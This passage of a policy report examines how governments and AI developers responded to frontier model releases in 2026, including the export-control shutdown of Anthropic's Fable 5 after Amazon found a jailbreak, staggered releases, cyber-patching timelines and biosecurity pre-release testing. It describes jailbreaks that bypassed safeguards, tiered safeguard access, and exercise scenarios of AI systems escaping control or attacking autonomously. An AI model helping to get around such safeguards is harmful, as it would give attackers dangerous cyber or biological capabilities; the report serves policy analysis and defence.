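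According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that these letters do not require formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

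The government acted quickly, but the legal basis for its action is questionable. Under the export regulations, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. But users of a hosted model receive only its answers, not its parameters or code. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, points out that the export bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules and has said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country.

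Commerce could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, so access gives away part of the technology. Rozenshtein finds the authority at least plausible on its face. But he notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which it would hardly have needed if the law already clearly covered it. A legal technology company challenged the order in court on June 23, a week before Commerce lifted it.

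The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check who its users were. A developer that could verify nationality might keep serving Americans, in which case the same order would have much less effect.

The emergency powers act lets the president restrict dealings in which foreigners have an interest, and American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the act exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. According to the Harvard Law Review, the act is a weaker legal basis than the export rules.

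European officials have clearer authority than American officials. RUSI contrasts the published legal basis for the Commission's access to models with the American order's classified threshold. But no public case shows how long a Commission evaluation would take.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 is the public version, and Mythos 5 is the partners' version, which has fewer safeguards. The dates below come mainly from Herrera and Nolan, Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), and two Anthropic posts, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Times are Eastern.

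- **Weeks before launch:** The US government, the British AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Anthropic tells the government several times that it plans to launch on June 9, and the government does not object, according to a source close to the company.
- **June 9:** Anthropic releases both models.
- **June 11:** Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, is on a call with White House officials about something else. He mentions that Amazon's researchers have found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that gets around its safeguards. The officials send him to Bessent, and the two speak the same day. At least five other companies call senior officials that evening and the next morning.
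- **June 12:** Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. they give it 90 minutes. The export-control letter arrives at 5:21 p.m., and both models are offline by about 10 p.m.
- **June 14 to 16:** Anthropic's senior engineers meet officials in Washington, but the talks end without agreement.
- **June 26:** Commerce lets a list of American organisations use Mythos 5 again.
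- **June 30:** Commerce lifts the controls. Fable 5 returns to the public the next day.

Officials needed little more than a day to get from Jassy's call to a shutdown. If Amazon had found the jailbreak two days before launch instead of two days after, officials could have stopped the release in time. But the weeks of testing had not produced a finding the administration was willing to act on.

It is harder to say why. Government testers may have missed this jailbreak, or found similar ones and judged them minor. Who raised the concern, and with whom, probably mattered too. The head of one of the world's largest companies took it to a cabinet secretary who was already worried about Mythos, and a routine test result from CAISI would be unlikely to get the same attention.

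The NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. Relations with Anthropic had soured after the company added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the administration had approved for Mythos access. The administration therefore had the time and the means to act before June 9, but it waited for a specific failure.

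Kessler told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and pointed to CAISI as the office that assesses models. A US official also said the government ran its own tests, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Less than a day passed between Jassy's call and the ultimatum, so any test of Amazon's report before the ultimatum must have been quick.

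The legal tool mattered at least as much as the time available. For most of June 12, officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model, but it did not. After the letter arrived, Anthropic disagreed just as strongly but took the model down within five hours.

Lifting the controls took 18 days. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that spots and blocks dangerous requests, and says the classifier stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had rejected earlier changes as inadequate. One department could impose the controls by letter without the others' agreement, but the official said the heads of various agencies had to be satisfied before the models could return. One source thought the government had involved far more agencies than a single technical problem needed.

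### Whether the order was justified

The case for the order starts with Anthropic's own statement that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus as saying that a company which describes its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes it. Two days after the launch, the government had a report of a jailbreak that could bypass the safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, described the jailbreak as enabling a "cyber weapon" and said the administration turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

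Another argument is that officials could not be sure on June 12 how broad the jailbreak was. A few days without Fable would inconvenience its users, but criminals with a broad jailbreak might do irreversible damage.

Anthropic's main reply is that other models can do what the jailbreak got Fable to do. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

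Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outside experts supported it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask. Other security specialists wrote to the administration that competing models had the same weakness.

An administration official said that other models did not worry the government because they fell below the level Mythos had set. This is reasonable in principle, since a flaw in a stronger model's safeguards could expose more dangerous abilities. But the flaw would have to expose enough of them, and the government has published no evidence that this one did. Anthropic says nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

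On the technical question, the public evidence favours Anthropic. It is less clear whether officials should have known this on June 12. They could easily have defended a short pause while CAISI tried the same prompts on GPT-5.5, which would probably have taken hours or days. An 18-day ban that covered allied governments and Anthropic's own foreign staff is much harder to defend, particularly as the letter contained no details of the danger. The ban also broke products that other companies had built on the model.

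Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wants a law with a fair and open process, and it complained that the order was neither fair nor open.

### GPT-5.6, two weeks later

OpenAI was preparing its own release while Anthropic's models were offline.

- **Late May to late June:** OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 to the government over about a month. Chief executive Sam Altman has meetings at the White House in early June.
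- **June 24:** Altman discusses the model with Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who wants to be sure that all the relevant parts of government have tested and approved it.
- **June 25:** News breaks that two White House offices, those of the National Cyber Director and of science and technology policy, have asked OpenAI to limit the release.
- **June 26:** About 20 companies get the model.
- **July 7:** A source says the administration has agreed to a broad launch, following tests by CAISI. OpenAI announces the date that night.
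- **July 9:** OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public.

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes the GPT-5.6 request as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. The administration had let Fable launch and waited for someone to find a problem, but nobody has reported a specific flaw behind the GPT-5.6 request. Its standard for intervening therefore seems to have changed within two weeks, from a discovered problem to a high level of capability.

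Despite a month of previews, OpenAI did not expect the government to approve each customer, though it knew it might have to stagger the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It is unclear how much of that month officials spent testing the model. "Previewing" can mean a demonstration in a meeting, which is closer to notice than to early access.

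*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent the government names of customers and received feedback on them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes this more mildly, saying that the company had shared its partners' participation with the government. OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions during the tests. According to Quartz (2026), Altman later described a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns for the company to resolve.

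The White House denies that any of this was an approval process. An official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. That is probably correct as a matter of law. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best products overnight, and Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the voluntary route. Under those conditions, a request can be almost as effective as an order, and it leaves no document for a court to review.

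The request may not have delayed OpenAI much. The company already planned two more weeks of tests by human attackers before the general release, which Altman hoped would come a couple of weeks after the limited one. The public waited 13 days for the model, but OpenAI might have held it back for part of that time anyway.

The public benefit of the wait is just as hard to measure. Neither CAISI nor OpenAI has said publicly which safeguards changed because of the tests. Sacks, who had defended the action against Anthropic, now warned that the country was departing from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* also reports that two security evaluations had found Chinese systems level with the best American models on cybersecurity. If those evaluations were right, delaying one American model would have done very little to hold back attackers.

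### How long governments take to decide

The Fable decision was fast partly because few people had to agree to it. Lutnick acted at the president's direction, using a tool his own department controlled, against a company that could turn its model off. Studies of AI emergencies suggest decisions would be slower without those advantages.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest timetable. In one scenario, the US government discovers that a company's AI system is rapidly speeding up AI research and may soon escape control. The paper proposes that within 48 hours the government halt the system's development, secure its parameters against theft and bring together AI and security experts. Later steps, such as a national research project or a treaty with China, would take weeks to years. These times are planning targets and are not based on measurements.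 The Fable shutdown shows that a government can meet the 48-hour target for a hosted model, at least when it only wants the model switched off.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on crisis simulations in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had no independent way to judge the model and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. In the second half, an open-weight competitor with the same abilities appeared, so any leverage they had over the first developer was now of little use.

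In four American exercises, officials and experts responded to a simulated huge cyberattack from an unknown source. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, found that participants wanted completely different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system acting on its own. Participants did not learn that AI agents were responsible until about a week later in the game's timeline. Many thought the country had neither a detailed plan for responding to such an attack nor the means to carry out such a plan. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, ran a related exercise on biological threats ten times with 119 participants. There, the main disagreement was more basic and concerned whether to restrict AI models or go after the people who might misuse them.

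These exercises can't be used to estimate how many days a real cabinet would take. The American cyberattack sessions lasted two hours, and the organisers supplied the facts. The exercises are more useful for identifying which questions delay a decision. In June 2026 officials skipped most of those questions but faced some of them during the 18 days it took to lift the controls, when agencies had to work out how good Anthropic's safeguards needed to be.

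Most proposals for faster decisions try to settle such questions in advance. Chatham House, a British think tank, recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements that governments draft before a crisis. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) would give developers 24 hours to report an incident, by emergency phone line if necessary, and have one agency coordinate containment. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, wants AI companies to help update the government's cyber incident playbooks and join regular exercises. China added AI security incidents to its national emergency plan in February 2025, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), though listing them does not by itself speed up decisions.

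Wasil and colleagues also recommended a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency. Such a hotline would have been a better way to deliver Amazon's report than a remark on a call about something else.

An agreed scale for jailbreaks might have helped even more. After the controls ended, Anthropic proposed one that it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things. With such a scale in place on June 11, officials would have known to try the prompts on other models before sending a letter. However, the government would have to trust a scale drafted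 in part by companies whose own products it would be used to assess.

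## Preparing cyber defences before a release

In June 2026 the Commerce Department had Fable 5 taken offline within hours. Repairing the software that such a model can attack takes far longer, because thousands of organisations have to do the work. This repair time is the action time in the response-time test. Giving defenders a model early helps only if they finish a good part of the repairs before attackers get a comparable model.

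### Five steps from flaw to repair

Mythos Preview found a serious flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have used the flaw to forge security certificates and run a fake bank website that looked legitimate. Before the discovery could protect anyone, someone had to confirm that the flaw was real, wolfSSL's developers had to write a fix and distribute it in a new version, and the owners of affected devices had to install that version.

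AI has sped up the first step, finding software flaws, the most. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found fewer than 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and more than 85% in 2026.

Confirming flaws still depends on people. Anthropic hired six security firms to reproduce the flaws its models find in open-source software, judge how serious they are and write reports for the maintainers, the often unpaid programmers who look after the code. By early October the models had found over 29,000 possible flaws, but people had reviewed only about 6,000 of them.

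Most of the candidate flaws that people review are real. By November 2 the firms had confirmed 94.2% of 6,376, according to Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard of open-source findings. That percentage overstates how many reports are useful, because it includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that maintainers see no reason to fix. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine.

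Writing a fix for a serious flaw took two weeks on average, according to Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up. Companies fixing their own code can move much faster. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans code and suggests fixes, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. But someone still has to check AI-written patches, since they can introduce new flaws.

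The timing of distribution depends partly on a convention among security researchers, who normally publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a fix comes out if that is sooner. For a flaw found on April 7, when Anthropic announced that partners had Mythos Preview, the 90 days ended on July 6. The public got Fable 5 27 days before that, so a maintainer could have met the usual deadline and still have released the fix after the public had the model.

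### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

In its launch announcement, Anthropic (2026) named 11 of the roughly 50 organisations that got Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Nine were technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, and the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software.

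By May 22 the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

*Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Anthropic's partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these had a high or critical rating. The figures come from a survey that only some partners answered. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, but outsiders can't check that estimate.

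They also can't tell how many of the 129,000 flaws the partners have fixed. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own products quietly, so outsiders can measure only the open-source work (KIberblick, *Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic has published figures for that work that allow a comparison. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the totals for May.

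| Date | Open-source flaws reported to maintainers | Known to be fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 22, high and critical severity only | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| May 22, all severities | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| November 2, all severities | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a known fix doubled, but the number without one tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. At that rate of fixing, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic stopped reporting new flaws. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Anthropic misses some unannounced fixes and some unchecked reports will turn out to be wrong.

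VulnCheck, a security company that has followed the project since April, is more critical. It found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger that accompanies Anthropic's dashboard, 15 more than in early September. It is unclear why the ledger and the dashboard differ so much. KIberblick compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's numbers and concluded that part of it is correct and part rests on a misreading. Even by Anthropic's higher count, seven out of eight reported flaws had no known fix.

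More worryingly, the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 in two months, according to VulnCheck. The longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to discover the same flaw, and that person might be an attacker.

VulnCheck also counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two, which it takes as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. This is weak evidence because the programme aims to fix flaws before attackers learn of them, and the public had no access to a model of this class during the programme's first two months. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) makes a fairer complaint, that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust numbers it would not explain. Anthropic says it withholds details because publishing unfixed flaws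 would put users at risk. In an October post launching further help for infrastructure operators and open-source projects, Anthropic (2026) conceded that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

The White House's objection in the spring to giving 70 more organisations access may have delayed some of this work. The first 50 partners found an average of at least 200 serious flaws each in about six weeks. At that rate, the 70 would have found at least 14,000 in the same time, though the first partners probably had unusually large amounts of code. Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations on June 2. It said many were from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which the first group had barely covered. If the 70 came from the same sectors, the objection delayed work on the systems that take longest to repair.

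### How long organisations take to install fixes

A fix protects only the systems where it has been installed. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) summarises Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which found that the median time to patch rose from 32 to 43 days in a year. Organisations fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.

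Qualys, which sells software for managing such repairs, published more detailed data from over 10,000 organisations in *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026). On the day CISA added a critical flaw to the catalogue in 2025, 85% of affected systems lacked the fix. 63% still lacked it after a week, 33% after 21 days and 12% after 90 days. The systems slowest to be fixed tend to be forgotten servers, remote laptops and machines whose owners keep postponing the work.

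Organisations closed about 473 million cases of these flaws in 2025, up from 73 million in 2022, but new cases arrived faster. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35% of cases were still open after 28 days in 2025, compared with 27% the year before. A model that finds thousands of additional flaws adds to a workload that organisations already can't finish.

Speed also varies a lot by sector. Cobalt, a company that tests clients' security by attacking their systems, reports that healthcare organisations took a median of 58 days to resolve serious findings, compared with 20 days in hospitality. Those medians appear to exclude unresolved findings. Cobalt also calculates a half-life, the time until half of all serious findings are resolved, which was 244 days in healthcare and 43 in transportation. The findings include many problems besides missing patches, so the figures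 are only a rough guide to how quickly a hospital would install an update.

Government deadlines don't guarantee that flaws are fixed quickly. CISA can order federal civilian agencies to fix a flaw by a certain date, but it has no such power over private companies. In April 2024 it gave agencies seven days to fix a flaw that spies had exploited in Cisco equipment. Tenable found in a 2025 analysis that the government sector took 116 days on average to fix it, though that sector may include state and local bodies that the order did not bind. The slowest sectors were education, energy and utilities, and shipping and transportation.

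Attackers are much faster than defenders. Google's threat researchers, cited by Qualys, estimated that attackers began exploiting flaws an average of seven days before disclosure in 2025, compared with one day before in 2024. Qualys separately examined 52 prominent flaws and found that attackers had exploited half of them before disclosure. In 88% of cases, the average organisation finished its repairs after the attacks had begun.

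These averages cover only flaws that somebody attacked. Qualys estimates that fewer than 1% of published flaws are confirmed to be remotely exploitable and in use by attackers, so most unpatched flaws never cause a breach. But defenders don't know in advance which ones will, and a model that can write working attacks would let criminals exploit more of the flaws.

### How many systems remain exposed on release day

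A simple calculation gives a sense of what 30 or 90 days can achieve. Suppose organisations patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every *H* days. After *t* days, the share still exposed is

share exposed = 0.5^(t/H)

If *H* is 60 days, a figure chosen only for illustration, 71% of systems remain exposed after 30 days and 35% after 90. The second row of the table repeats the calculation with Verizon's median of 43 days, which is also Cobalt's half-life for transportation.

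| Time to repair half the systems | Exposed after 30 days | Exposed after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days (illustrative) | 71% | 35% |
| 43 days (Verizon's median) | 62% | 23% |
| 244 days (Cobalt's half-life for healthcare) | 92% | 77% |

Verizon's median of 43 days to repair known exploited flaws is probably too optimistic for planning cyber defences before a release. If organisations repair only 26% of these flaws, they can't be repairing half of them within 43 days, so the median presumably counts only completed repairs.

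The formula also assumes that organisations keep working at the same rate, but they repair the easy systems first. In the Qualys data, exposure fell from 85% to 33% in three weeks. At that rate it would have dropped below 2% by day 90, but it was still 12%. Each extra week of notice therefore brings a smaller gain unless someone deals with the neglected machines.

Qualys still found faster patching than the table suggests, with a third of systems left exposed after three weeks. But its data cover flaws that attackers were already exploiting, which organisations treat as urgent. Before a model's release, defenders have to install fixes for flaws that nobody is known to have attacked. Qualys found that organisations had patched only 12.1% of cases before CISA listed the flaw as exploited, down from 16.6% a year earlier.

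Organisations can't start installing a fix until it has been written. This estimate assumes that finding and confirming a flaw takes a week, writing the fix takes the two weeks Anthropic reported, and organisations then repair half of the remaining exposed systems every 43 days. GPT-5.6 spent 13 days with partners, so the public would have got the model before the fix was ready. The 63 days between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 would have left organisations 42 days to install the fix, and about 51% of systems would still have been exposed at the public release. Reducing exposure to 10% would take 164 days in total.

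A few weeks with a model before its release can make a real difference for software that is quick to update. A cloud company can repair its own servers and protect all its customers at once, and browsers such as Firefox usually update themselves. Hospitals and power companies often have to test an update and schedule downtime before installing it, so the model may be released before they have started.

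### Daybreak

OpenAI began its own defensive programme, Daybreak, in May. According to The Hacker News (2026), it builds on a coding tool that maps likely ways to attack software, tests suspected flaws in isolation and proposes fixes. Organisations had to ask OpenAI for a scan or contact its sales team. The programme initially offered three versions of GPT-5.5: the ordinary model, the same model with fewer restrictions for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a permissive version for authorised attacks on a client's systems.

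In June, OpenAI released the full GPT-5.5-Cyber to trusted defenders. OpenAI reported that it scored 85.6% on CyberGym, compared with 81.8% for ordinary GPT-5.5. The company also shifted its focus from finding flaws to repairing them, and recruited partners including Accenture, Cisco, CrowdStrike and IBM. It explained that "Vulnerability reports, on their own, do not protect anyone," as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program*. OpenAI added GPT-5.6-Cyber on August 10, a month after GPT-5.6 became available to the public, according to its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

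Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview about two months before the public had a model of its class, whereas Daybreak members mostly get fewer restrictions on a model that is already public. Daybreak members' advantage can continue after release, but only while the safeguards on the public version hold.

In October, Anthropic also opened its most capable models to vetted security teams, with three levels of access (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). It tested the levels on 50 simulated hacking tasks, using Claude Opus 5.5. The safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users and 46 for members with defensive access. For members authorised to carry out test attacks, the safeguards blocked nothing, and the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as without safeguards, The Hacker News reported. Defenders can therefore continue preparing after a hosted model is released, provided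 that nobody finds a jailbreak like the one that led to Fable 5's withdrawal, but they have to finish before the release of an open-weight model.

### Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409 also tried to speed up repairs by giving the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with voluntary participation from AI companies and infrastructure operators. The text, which Paul Hastings reproduces, requires the Treasury to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on July 14, 42 days after Trump signed the order.

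Gold Eagle, the Trump administration's clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities, coordinates efforts to find, confirm and repair flaws across American critical infrastructure with help from frontier models, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). Open-source software providers also take part. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that Gold Eagle was already operating when officials announced it, and that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross promised coordination "at a speed and scale never seen before".

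A clearinghouse could help most with confirming and prioritising reported flaws. If several AI companies scan the same code, a shared record would stop them from reporting the same flaw to maintainers several times. The clearinghouse could also advise a power company on which of a hundred new patches to install first, which is useful because so few flaws ever lead to an attack. Such help is already needed, because excess reports have forced some programmes that accept or reward them to close, including curl's, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*.

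Gold Eagle has less influence over the last step. It cannot make a private hospital install an update, and it does not supply staff to do so. It also creates a risk if it stores details of unfixed flaws in one place, since a thief could steal them all. The government has not published how many flaws have gone through the clearinghouse or how long they took to fix, so it is too early to say whether Gold Eagle has shortened any of these steps.

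### Who should get a model first

Critics of selective access argue that it protects the largest companies and leaves everyone else exposed. Glasswing's founding partners were almost all big American firms. But their work also protects others, because a small bank that runs Microsoft software benefits when Microsoft fixes it. Anthropic's open-source scans reach further, and its published findings include a flaw in DHIS2, a health information system that many lower-income countries use.

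Access to Mythos would probably not help a small water utility much. The utility rarely writes its own software, and its main problem is having too few people to install fixes. It may also run old or custom equipment that no large partner has checked. Money and staff would help such an operator more than early access to a model. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months for groups that include local governments, infrastructure operators and community banks. Anthropic's new infrastructure programme sends engineers to work on site with the people who protect industrial control systems. This seems closer to what a utility needs, though few operators can get that much help.

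The objection is stronger for allied countries. They have software of their own that American companies have no reason to examine, and their access to the models depends on decisions in Washington. The June expansion covered organisations in more than 15 countries, but ten days later the export-control letter cut off every foreign user. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was not confirmed to have a Mythos model until September. An ally without access can install the patches that partners release but can't use a model to look for flaws in its own systems before attackers do.

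Wider access, however, gives thieves more places to steal from. Partners of a hosted model don't hold its parameters, so thieves are more likely to steal an account, which Anthropic can close within minutes, or a list of unfixed flaws, which nobody can recall. If each organisation had an independent 1% chance of such a leak in a given period, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of at least one leak would be 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. Anthropic required the new partners to meet its security standards before they got access, which should reduce the risk but can't eliminate it.

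The best candidates for early access are organisations whose fixes protect many others, regardless of their size or country. A small team that maintains a widely used library may deserve access before a large bank. Operators that mainly install other people's fixes could receive patches and help installing them instead of an account, which someone might steal. The case for keeping the group small weakens over time. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If that happens, a leaked account would give an attacker little they could not get elsewhere.

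## Preparing biological defences before a release

A few weeks' notice of a model helps much less in biology than in cybersecurity. A software company can write a fix and send it to every customer, but protecting people from a new virus requires tests, drugs and vaccines, which scientists have to develop, try out on volunteers and manufacture before health workers can deliver them.

Advance notice of a model also gives scientists little information they can use to prepare biological defences. Glasswing partners could use Mythos Preview to find the same software flaws that an attacker would find, but a biologist who hears that a new model is good at virology still doesn't know which disease to prepare for.

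Defenders may have more time to respond to biological weapons than to cyberattacks. A criminal with a capable model might attack a computer the same day, but someone who wants a biological weapon still has slow physical work to do. If the model is hosted, its developer can watch for suspicious use during that time. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*.

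### What fits into 30 days

The table sorts some defensive measures by the time they take. The COVID-19 figures start on January 11, 2020, when scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and end with emergency authorisation in Britain (for the vaccine) or the United States (for the drugs).

| Measure | Time needed | Possible in 30 days? |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening a model's refusals (GPT-6.2 Astra, 2026) | About 11 days from the testers' first access | Yes |
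| Warning DNA companies so that they check orders and customers more strictly | Days to weeks (a rough guess, with no public example) | Yes, at companies that already screen |
| Laboratory trial of how much models help novices (2025) | 8 weeks, plus analysis | No |
| Vaccine for a new threat, international target | 100 days | No |
| Existing drug for a new disease (remdesivir) | 111 days | No |
| New vaccine (Pfizer-BioNTech) | 326 days | No |
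| New drug (Paxlovid) | 711 days | No |
| Screening at more than 80% of DNA companies | Goal for 2030 | No |

### Vaccines, drugs and surveillance

The 100-day target comes from the 100 Days Mission, an international effort to have safe, effective and affordable tests, drugs and vaccines within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. The COVID-19 vaccine took more than three times as long, even though governments spent heavily on it and researchers had already studied related viruses.

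The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat published its *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* in January 2026. According to Health Policy Watch's *Geopolitical risk is undermining global pandemic preparedness*, the report concludes that meeting the 100-day target is not possible in many areas, because investment is falling and the work depends on a few funders.

A model's release would not start the 100 days, even if scientists could meet the target. The 166 days of notice in the worked EU example would not help either, because the notification does not include the name of a pathogen.

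If testers found that a model could help someone use particular known diseases as weapons, officials could check how much vaccine and medicine they already hold and how quickly they could distribute it. Known diseases seem to be the more immediate danger. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. A month is long enough to count a stockpile but not to enlarge it, because that requires finding money, signing contracts and waiting for factories.

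Disease surveillance takes years to build as well, and it has to be running before an outbreak. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) examines how existing monitoring failed during COVID-19 and calls for systems built for continuous readiness. Outbreaks in 2025, including mpox, Ebola and measles, exposed persistent weaknesses in early detection, according to the preparedness secretariat's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026).

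### Tightening a model's safeguards

Developers can strengthen safeguards much faster. The best public example is OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, described in the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models for developers. SecureBio got access to the model on October 26, and the public release followed 22 days later, on November 17. Apollo Research had only a few days with GPT-6 Astra.

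OpenAI trains Astra 6.2 to refuse dangerous requests, and separate filters block requests that the model might accept. SecureBio switched to a version without the filters and asked it for help evading the checks that companies make on DNA orders. The model refused only 2.1% of the time, whereas earlier models had always refused. SecureBio delivered its first findings on October 30. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request, apparently as part of an update on November 6.

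This is a clearer case of testing that led a developer to change a model before release than anything on record from the government institutes. The change probably made little difference to ordinary users, because every version blocked the requests when the filters were on. The repair matters if someone gets around the filters, or if OpenAI turns them off for a trusted researcher who then misuses the model.

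Safeguards tested before a release may also change soon afterward. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August 7, 59 days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they stopped too many harmless requests. The model still refused work in fields such as virology and toxicology. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same biology questions on different days. To know how well a model is protected, officials therefore have to keep testing it after release.

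Developers could also give medical researchers early access, much as Glasswing did for software companies. Anthropic already lets biomedical organisations apply for the less restricted Mythos models, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Early access might speed up the design of a drug or vaccine, but a month's head start would do little to shorten trials or manufacturing.

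### Screening DNA orders

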